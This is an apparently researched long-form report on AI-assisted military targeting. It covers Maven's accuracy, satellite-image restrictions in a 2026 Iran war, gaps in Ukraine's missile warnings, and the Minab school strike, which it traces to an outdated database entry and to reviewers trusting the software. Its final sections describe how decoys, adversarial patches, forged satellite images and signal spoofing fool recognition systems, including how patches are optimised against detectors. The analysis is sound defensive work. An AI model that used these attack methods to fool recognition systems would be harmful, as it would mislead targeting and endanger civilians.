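The 60 per cent figure depends on the mix of images, as in the snow example. If a fifth of the images were taken in poor conditions and Maven got 30 per cent of those right, it got about 68 per cent of the rest right. The summary gives neither the mix nor the analysts' accuracy in poor conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the software and how much to images that nobody could read well. It also doesn't separate false negatives, such as a missed launcher, from false positives, such as a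 bus labelled as a launcher. Only false positives can put a civilian vehicle on a target list.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published newer figures. Developers have had more than two years to retrain the recognition models, so Maven may now be considerably better. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell how much it has improved, or whether it has improved in poor conditions.

The 60 per cent figure measures how well the software identifies objects in images, so it does not imply that 800 of the more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the Iran war were mistakes. A strike list also draws on databases, intercepted communications and human review, and many targets in Iran were fixed installations, which are easier to recognise than hidden vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the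 targets at the front because troops camouflage them. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets that are not hidden. The strike on the Minab school appears to have had a different cause, an outdated record.

### The 2026 limits on Middle East imagery

A target recognition system needs current images, and so do outsiders who check its results. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in an American journalism magazine, reports that the company restricted access to its images in three steps during the Iran war.

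| Date announced | Restriction on new images | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Four-day delay | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | 14-day delay | The same area, all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold, backdated to about 9 March | An area chosen by the US government |

Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Planet expected the hold to last until the end of the war. The hold was still in place in May.

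With daily coverage and no delay, a customer's newest picture is about a day old at most. A 14-day delay makes it 14 or 15 days old. When the indefinite hold began, the newest picture was already almost four weeks old, and it kept getting older. It could still show where a runway was, but it was almost useless for finding a mobile launcher. Poorly designed software that looks for changes between pictures may report no change both when nothing has happened and when no new picture has arrived. The display should therefore show the date of the latest image beside the result.

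Accounts conflict on whether the US government asked companies to withhold satellite images. In March, Planet and Vantor both told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. In April, Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet's two statements can both be true, because the request may have come after the March delays and the company described compliance as voluntary. Vantor's account is harder to reconcile with Planet's. Vantor, which was also blocking images of American and allied bases, told CJR that it had received no explicit request from Washington and that its policies had been consistent for years. The government may not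 have contacted every company, or officials may have made the request informally. The agencies that might have settled the matter declined to comment or did not reply.

The government can order such a restriction under a rule known as shutter control. The licences of American satellite companies let it make them withhold images for national security, though it has never formally used this power. Since 2020 it has also promised that any restriction will cover the "smallest area" and "shortest period necessary". A voluntary request lets officials get a similar result without an order that someone could check against those limits.

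Planet said it delayed images in March because an enemy could use fresh ones to target allied troops and civilians. The concern is reasonable, but CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran has its own sources. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, welcomed Planet's openness and agreed that enemies should not get commercial images for targeting. He thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. He guessed that officials wanted to avoid more embarrassing discoveries. Lair's argument is strongest for mobile targets, since a bunker or radar station will probably still be there after two weeks.

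The images that remained available were skewed too. Vantor's public releases mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, while Iran released pictures of its successful strikes on bases used by American forces. Either collection alone would have given a one-sided view of the damage, even if every image was authentic. Washington Post reporters checked the Iranian pictures against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. The older Planet images also showed ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in Iran's release.

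Missing images also make forgeries harder to expose, because there may be no recent genuine picture for comparison. The hold mainly affected outsiders who could have found errors, such as the journalists who had used Planet's early images to document the strike on the Minab school. It did not necessarily affect the US military's targeting, since the military has government satellites. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, told CJR that outside checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute; even the original four-day delay was longer than that.

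### Ukraine's missing missile warnings

Governments can also control access to warning data. Ukraine relies on American infrared satellites to learn of Russian ballistic missile launches, and some of those missiles reach their targets within a few minutes. On the evening of 12 October 2026, Russia fired five ballistic missiles at Kyiv, and two people died. The air alerts sounded only after several explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Allies failed to warn Ukraine of impending missile attack, Zelensky says*. UA.News' *The Great Political Game* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian air force said it had not received word of the launches in time and that radar had detected the missiles only during the attack.

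Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska reported for Bloomberg, in *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks*, that an attack on the night of 18 October was the third that week without the usual warning. Russia fired 16 ballistic missiles in several waves, and the Ukrainian air force received data before the second wave but not before the first. On 20 October, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warnings had resumed after talks with American officials, including a call with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to KIOS's *Zelenskyy says early warning system for Russian missile attacks resumes* (2026).

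Officials gave several explanations for the first gap. PBS News' *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026) reports that a senior Ukrainian official said Ukraine had been told of a "failure", which suggested a cause such as the weather. The foreign minister blamed the type of weapon Russia had used, and the air force blamed a technical fault on the partners' side. On 19 October Rubio said there had been a software glitch "a few nights ago", which the US European Command was dealing with. He did not say this explained the latest attack, according to Fakti.bg's *Marco Rubio*. Babel's *The US Secretary of State says there may have been problems* quotes him as saying he did not know for sure what had happened that night.

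Some Ukrainian officials suspected that the United States had withheld data deliberately. Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and a Ukrainian official said that American negotiators had threatened to cut off intelligence. An American representative denied making a direct threat. The United States had already paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine once, in March 2025. Bloomberg's unnamed sources believed that the Americans had withheld data before the first wave on 18 October and restored it before the second. President Trump and a senior Pentagon official denied any change, and Rubio said "there's been no pause", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zelensky says early warning system for Russian missile attacks on Ukraine resume*.

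The public evidence doesn't establish the cause. The threats and the precedent make a deliberate restriction plausible, but an intermittent software fault could also have blocked the first warning and let the second through. The return of the warnings after Rubio's call fits either explanation, because a complaint can speed up a repair or change a policy. Weather alone is a weaker explanation. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work, and can Europe replace the U.S* (2026) points out that cloud doesn't necessarily prevent an infrared satellite from detecting a launch.

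The same article identifies the records that would narrow down the cause: when the sensors detected each launch, when the system generated a warning, and whether anyone sent it to Ukraine in time. If the sensors detected a launch but the system generated no warning, the fault probably lay in the processing. If the system generated a warning that never reached Ukraine, investigators would need to look for a broken connection or an instruction to withhold it. Neither government has published these records.

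Whatever caused the gap, it changed what a lack of messages meant. Software that overestimates how often launch notices arrive will make an unannounced test look more dangerous than it is. But when no warnings arrived, software that still assumed a reliable connection would make the city look safer than it was.

A regular status message, like the ones NORAD used to test its lines in 1980, would help Ukrainian crews tell a quiet night from a broken connection. But it can't reveal whether a fault or a decision earlier in the chain has left the data incomplete, because the line would still work. To check for that, Ukraine would need warnings from satellites that the United States does not control. Fabian Hoffmann, of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, told Reuters that Ukraine's European allies had "very limited" ability to replace the American data. France and Germany are still developing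 their own space-based system for detecting missile launches.

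## How an outdated record led to the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Satellite images had shown a school there for years before the war, but the US military's targeting database still listed the building as part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force.

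The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The public evidence about the causes consists of satellite images and what officials have told journalists, mostly on condition of anonymity.

### The deaths and who was responsible

Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has produced the most detailed independent count. It has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The general prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156 in April, including 120 students and a teacher's unborn child, according to DeCamp (2026), *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

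Other totals are higher. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead and later at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180, and a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times ran in June as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gave nearly 200. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The totals differ by more than 40, but the two detailed counts differ by only three in the number of children.

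In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who doubted the toll because only Iranian officials had confirmed it. She also asked why boys would have been in a girls' school. The Associated Press has since found that the school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, and Airwars did not rely on the Iranian government's total.

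The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. No other country in the war uses Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in July that it might never be possible to say what happened. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the strike "deliberate" and claimed that one aim was to tie up Iranian forces in rescue work.

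The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". This finding differs from Iran's claim that American officers knew they were aiming at a school. The reporting so far suggests a mistake about what the building was.

### From naval base to school

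The school building was originally part of the Guard's naval base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and puts the addition of separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt. Google Earth images show a play area as early as 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how the school had also been online for years, including on its own website.

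The base next door was still in use. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, treats the Guard's naval buildings on the block as a lawful target and says the main dispute is about the school building. The Associated Press reports that the school was inside the same outer wall as the base and that at least five buildings in the compound were hit. A record of the whole compound could therefore be broadly right but wrong about one building.

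Sources disagree about how the site was listed. Officials told Bloomberg that it was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One person told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. None of them said it was listed as a school.

### The note that never reached the database

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times reports that people reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry.

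Accounts differ on how explicit the note was. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the analyst had remarked on changes at the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The wording matters because changes such as new walls are common at military sites, but a school belongs on the military's no-strike list of protected places.

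The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the military's own intelligence service. The military built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and one organisation responsible for keeping its entry current. For the Minab building, that was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post.

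Neither had much reason to revisit the entry. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy was not a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. The problem was also old. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

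The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which would automate much of the updating, but the change is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. A faster database would not have helped in 2019 unless it also collected notes from the tool the analyst used, and the published reports do not say whether MARS would have.

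### From the database to the missile

In the last days of February, the administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Bloomberg's September investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list.

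The DIA sent Central Command the building's record with a code that labelled it a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates. Staff also entered the site into Maven, software that combines intelligence and ranks targets, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said Maven cut the time spent on the target lists from hours to several minutes.

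Several people should then have rechecked the target. Intelligence officers are expected to verify old DIA data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Another procedure, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional, although commanders must distinguish military from civilian objects. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for formal vetting.

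Lawyers also review proposed targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. The public does not know who approved this one. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification stayed high through every stage of review. The reviewers apparently all relied on the same classification, so their confidence is little evidence that it was correct.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 entries on a list are wrong, and each of three reviewers catches 80 per cent of the errors. If each reviewer checks the facts independently, about one list in 13 will contain at least one wrong entry after review. If the second and third reviewers only read what the first approved, without checking the facts themselves, an average of two wrong entries per list will remain.

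Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Images from 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, which were all there by 2017. If that age is right, either nobody looked closely at the building, or someone did and trusted the label more than the picture.

The short deadline made checking harder, but probably not impossible. If rechecking each target took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. The DIA and the geospatial agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands. These analysts had other work, though, and the Washington Post reports that planners had added hundreds of locations to the list in the preceding weeks. Three people familiar with vetting told the newspaper that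 older targets may not have been checked again.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. That team did not review the Minab site, partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, and that people already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. Officials could not say whether a review by the team would have raised doubts about the building.

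### What part AI played

In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. He writes that people compiled the target list over decades, missed the changes in the images, and overlooked or failed to add public information about the school. He argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

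Much of this account describes normal military practice. Albergotti's sources told him what reviewers would have done in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer to compare the images. Their evidence is stronger on where the wrong entry came from. An analyst saw the changes in 2019, long before Central Command used Maven to plan this war, and the error was already in the data.

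The September account, from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, covers what happened later. They said some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where that expectation came from. If the officials are right, reviewers had a reason to check the intelligence less carefully, because they thought the software had already checked it.

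Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that it is responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error, the Los Angeles Times reports. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir may therefore be right about the contract, and users may still have misunderstood what the software did.

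After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. That suggests Maven did not do this adequately before, although it does not prove that the missing safeguard caused the strike. It also weakens Albergotti's point about what AI could have caught, because software might well have found the school, but apparently nobody had set it up to do so.

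These accounts are fairly consistent. People left a wrong entry in the database, Maven helped put it on the first day's target list, and reviewers may have trusted the software to catch such errors. The reporting does not show that software chose the school by itself, or that the strike would have been avoided without AI. The building was probably on an older list, and the military has made the same kind of mistake without such software.

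In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and supplied the wrong target data for a strike in Belgrade. The bombs were meant for a Yugoslav arms agency but hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Maven's speed makes this weakness more dangerous, because a command can now act on far more outdated entries in a day.

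Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, blames both the data and the command. He told the Washington Post that feeding current and accurate data into a model was the "biggest challenge", and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism.

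### The unpublished investigation

Hegseth announced the full investigation on 13 March, under a general from outside Central Command. The investigators submitted their work in April, according to the Los Angeles Times. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the inquiry was "coming to an end". In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The military also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

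By September the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. It does not appear to have published the report by early December.

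The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. Negotiators were still working on the bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. The House version also would not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

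### Checks that could have caught the error

The most direct check would have been to compare images of the building over time. A program could have detected the new wall and entrances, and a person could then have looked at the painted playground. The comparison would have had to start with the images used for the original classification, because the building had become a school years earlier and a program comparing images from 2024 and 2026 might have found no change.

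Albergotti describes a practice in which reviewers asked for a computer comparison only if they had already noticed something odd. Comparing every target automatically would not depend on a reviewer noticing something first, but it would also flag many harmless changes. If a fifth of 1,000 sites had visibly changed, analysts would have 200 to examine before the first strike. Automatic comparison would also miss some changes in use, since a barracks that becomes a clinic may look the same from above.

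An expiry date would deal with records that nobody has looked at. The database could suspend a target once its supporting evidence was, say, two years old, until someone confirmed the target with a new image. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times after 2019, so the record would have seemed current if each review had reset the expiry date. The expiry period should therefore start from the date of the latest evidence of how the building is used, and the reviewer should have to name that evidence.

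Expiry dates also create work. A database of 10,000 targets with a two-year limit would need 5,000 reviews a year, or about 20 every working day. With too few analysts, valid targets could expire before anyone reviewed them, or staff could renew entries without properly checking them. A fixed limit would also apply equally to every site, although a bunker changes more slowly than a building on the edge of a town.

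Some targeting experts have proposed automatic cross-checks with public services such as Google Maps. This could have worked in Minab, since the school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings that Reuters found. Unlike another reading of the same MIDB entry, the check would also have been independent of that database.

Public maps also contain errors. A marker misplaced by 100 metres could put the school inside the base or the base inside the school. Many small schools and clinics may not be listed, so a building's absence from the map is weak evidence that it is military. The more than 30 Iranian schools called Shajareh Tayyebeh serve families close to the Guard and other state institutions, so a program searching for military links might count the name as support for the old classification. An enemy could also mark a real base as a school. A match should therefore send the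 target to a person for review, not clear or remove it automatically.

Linking the databases would have shown the analyst's remark to the people choosing targets. To keep analysts from ignoring the extra remarks, someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether each one justifies changing the entry, and a strike should wait until they decide.

Palantir's new function is the only one of these checks reported to be in use. A person familiar with it said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had caught or missed, or how often it was wrong. The function can only compare records it can reach, so if another analyst's warning is stored in a tool with no link to Maven, the software will miss that one too.

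## How decoys, altered images and false position signals deceive machines

An opponent can deliberately cause errors like the wrong database entry that led to the Minab strike, though nobody planted that one. They can change the scene in front of a sensor, the image on its way to an analyst, the signals used to fix a position, or the examples a program learns from. The right defence depends on where the deception enters. For example, a digital signature can show that nobody has altered a photograph, but a genuine photograph of a wooden rocket launcher would pass that test.

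### Decoys and camouflage

During the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles and built decoys for NATO pilots to bomb. Newsweek reported in 2000 that they had made artillery from logs and truck wheels, a missile launcher from the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons, and a false bridge from plastic sheeting. The Pentagon had said that NATO destroyed about 120 tanks. According to Newsweek, US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter found 14 destroyed tanks. NATO's own review counted 93 hits on tanks. Decoys probably don't explain the whole gap, because troops could have towed wrecks away and two pilots could have claimed the same tank.

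Ukraine has used the same method against Russia. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian troops had deployed wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their locations to warships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Officials supplied that count, and Ukraine stood to benefit from a high number.

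In both wars people chose the targets, so the decoys deceived pilots, drone crews and planners. In 2023 Russia began using a simpler trick that has caused trouble for software, laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone. She gave no error rates. A human analyst would still recognise the bomber, but few training images show aircraft covered in tyres, so this is a distribution shift that an opponent creates deliberately.

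Edward Geist, a RAND analyst, told the online magazine Coda Story that Russia covers its mobile intercontinental missiles with camouflage nets when they are parked. When they move, devices on the vehicles shine lasers at satellites to blind them, and crews put out decoy missiles. He also said that in tests of the computerised American air defences of the 1950s, most Soviet bombers would have got through, often with the help of simple decoys.

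Decoys can be useful even if an opponent eventually exposes them, because checking takes time. Suppose, hypothetically, that an army has 20 real launchers and 80 decoys, and a program flags 90 per cent of each as launchers. Its list then contains 90 objects, of which 18 are real. A heat camera then exposes 80 per cent of the flagged decoys but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the real launchers, removing about 58 decoys and two real launchers from the list. Roughly half of the 31 or so remaining objects are decoys, so about half of any strikes would still be wasted.

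### Printed patterns that hide a vehicle

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a recognition program fail. To design one, researchers take a copy of the program, or a similar one, and have a computer adjust the pattern until the program's "vehicle" score drops across many training images. A person would still see a car with a garish sticker on its roof.

Keeping the program secret gives only limited protection. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked a simple program that classified 73 per cent of small photographs correctly. With full knowledge of the program, they cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. When they simulated an attacker who had to guess the design and collect separate training images, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent.

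Those attacks changed the pixels of digital images directly. An army that wants to hide a real truck has to print a pattern that still works in sunlight, in dust and at a distance. Tests on digital images are therefore a poor guide to how well a printed pattern would hide the truck in the field.

Adversarial patches work well in digital tests. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an early study by Den Hollander and colleagues in which a patch cut an aerial detector's performance by 47 per cent. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which patches were digitally inserted into aerial images of a street. Patches on car roofs cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6. But random patterns in the same place cut it to 20, so covering the roof with almost anything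 would have caused most of the drop.

The main successful field test is older. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patterns on or beside three cars and filmed them from above. The detector's confidence that an object was present fell by 25 to 80 per cent, according to their table of results, although their text gives the upper figure as 85. Lower confidence does not always hide the car. Suppose a program reports everything it scores above 50 per cent, and it scores a car without a pattern at 90 per cent. A 25 per cent cut lowers the score to about 68, so the program still reports the car, but an 80 per cent cut lowers it to 18, which is too low to be reported.

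Woo and Lee also conclude that such patches work in the field. However, they credit their table of field results to Du and colleagues, whose results it matches line by line, so it is not independent evidence.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, calling the printed patches "entirely ineffective". They filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from a drone about 120 metres up, and ran the footage through four versions of a standard detector. They caution that they did not test systematically, that they judged some results by eye, and that none of the four detectors was state of the art.

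Distance may explain part of the disagreement. By Woo and Lee's description, the cameras in the successful test were only about 40 and 60 metres up. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of height in a simulation. They placed a two-metre decal on a vehicle and counted how often a program that had outlined the vehicle correctly then failed to do so. With the camera almost directly overhead, success fell steeply as it climbed:

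| Camera height | How often the decal worked |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The decal had little effect on programs that draw a box around each object. It fooled them in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 5 per cent for an ordinary decal of the same size.

A patch is much more effective if it has to work on only one image. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, and these patches removed 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels from the program's outline in areas the patch did not cover. A single patch designed for all vehicles and views removed 6.5 per cent. An army can't know in advance which pictures a drone will take, so it would need the weaker, general kind, although dramatic published examples may show patches designed for a single image.

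Shrestha and colleagues also stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. The decal never worked in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only success rates above 13.3 per cent, so it is consistent with the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent. The limit assumes that the 21 attempts were independent, but the photographs showed only seven poses. If results for the same pose tend to be alike, the true rate could be as high as 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

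The evidence suggests that patches are a bigger danger to software on low-flying drones than to software that reads satellite images. In an image with 0.3-metre pixels, a two-metre decal covers only about 44 pixels, so most of the pattern is lost.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches for hiding objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic papers imply, because cheaper and more practical methods often work better. They add that once someone notices a patch, developers can often easily update the program to resist it, and that combining cameras with radar and intercepted signals reduces the risk further. They left decoys to later research, although the best-documented wartime deceptions involve them.

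### Forged satellite images

In 2021 forging satellite images was still a research project. The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) describes how the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues trained a program on matching maps and satellite images of Seattle and Beijing. When they gave it a street map of Tacoma, a city near Seattle, it produced images of a real Tacoma neighbourhood with the buildings and greenery of the other two cities. The fakes were based on the real street map, so comparing them with a map would not have exposed them. Coda Story reports that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory have also made research images showing vegetation that did not exist.

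Forgeries later became common in wartime. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported, in The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, that people used AI to create or edit satellite images during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, but it gave no examples. Some misleading images from that conflict were real but falsely described. One supposedly showed a destroyed fighter at India's Adampur air base. Damien Symon, an independent imagery analyst, traced it to an image from before the fighting that showed an aircraft undergoing maintenance.

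During the 2026 Iran war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar that it said Iran had "completely destroyed". The post received millions of views. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain. A row of parked cars was in exactly the same positions in the original and in the supposed "after" image.

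Another forged image appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran kept its real aircraft elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. It fits a common wartime story in which a clever decoy makes a powerful enemy look foolish. Readers who know that armies do paint such outlines may have found it more believable.

The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the war, The Decoder reports. Most were ordinary scenes of explosions and burning ships, not satellite images. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that people had made some of the fake satellite images by hand, pasting signs of damage onto a genuine image.

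On 30 July 2026 Google made satellite images much easier to forge by adding a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place, type a description and receive an altered image. Google suggested harmless uses, such as restoring Pompeii to how it looked before the eruption. Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher, used the feature to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, as he describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Within hours other researchers had made images of bomb craters and waves of refugees, although Google had said it blocked harmful topics.

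Google withdrew the feature the next day while it worked on stronger safeguards. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts had reacted with horror. The withdrawal removed the easiest tool, but the Tehran Times image had appeared months before the feature existed.

All these forgeries were aimed at the public. AFP, The Decoder and Korda describe misled readers and newsrooms, but none reports a forged image entering a military warning or targeting system. Korda thinks such images are unlikely to start a war or influence targeting on their own, and worries more about panic and public opinion. An armed force that bombed the wrong place because of a forgery would have good reasons to keep quiet, so the public record can't show that this has never happened.

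### How a forgery could reach a military system

Forging an image from a government's own satellite is much harder than faking a picture posted online, which only has to convince people who have nothing to compare it with. The government chooses when and where to take the picture, receives it over an encrypted link and stores it on its own network. A forger would have to get into that network, insert an image with the right time and viewing angle, and then alter the images from later passes to match.

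Hartnett and colleagues point out that an intruder with that much access could do worse things than alter pictures. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematically designed patterns. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, such attacks.

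An intrusion can still do harm. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, told Coda Story that a hacker might want to feed a system unreliable data while leaving it running. In 1979, a NORAD training tape gave some idea of how convincing such data could look, although nobody loaded it with the intent to deceive.

Attackers can more easily alter satellite images that armed forces buy from commercial suppliers, because these pass through company computers before they reach military ones. Hartnett and colleagues note that altering images is a more realistic attack when one service collects them and another analyses them, because the attacker can change them in between. A company can digitally sign its files to protect them in transit, but the signature won't help if an intruder changes an image before the company signs it.

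Online reports are the most open route for forged images. Intelligence analysts read news and social media, particularly about places their own satellites rarely cover. A forged picture may first appear on an anonymous account, then in a newspaper, and finally in an intelligence summary that no longer mentions the account. If someone then enters the summary's conclusion in a database, the rumour may become an official record. The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 reached officers who were planning an operation, though nobody has said that a forged image was involved.

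The Decoder reports that during the Iran war, Der Spiegel removed several pictures that were very likely AI-generated. They came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other outlets, including Die Zeit and Stern, also received them from those databases. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guard platform into this chain without labelling them. An analyst who saw the same scene in five respected publications might have counted five sources when there was only one.

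### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors produce large position errors. The signals are also very weak when they reach the ground. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, and the user usually notices that the receiver has stopped working. Spoofing replaces them with stronger false signals, so the receiver keeps working but shows the wrong position.

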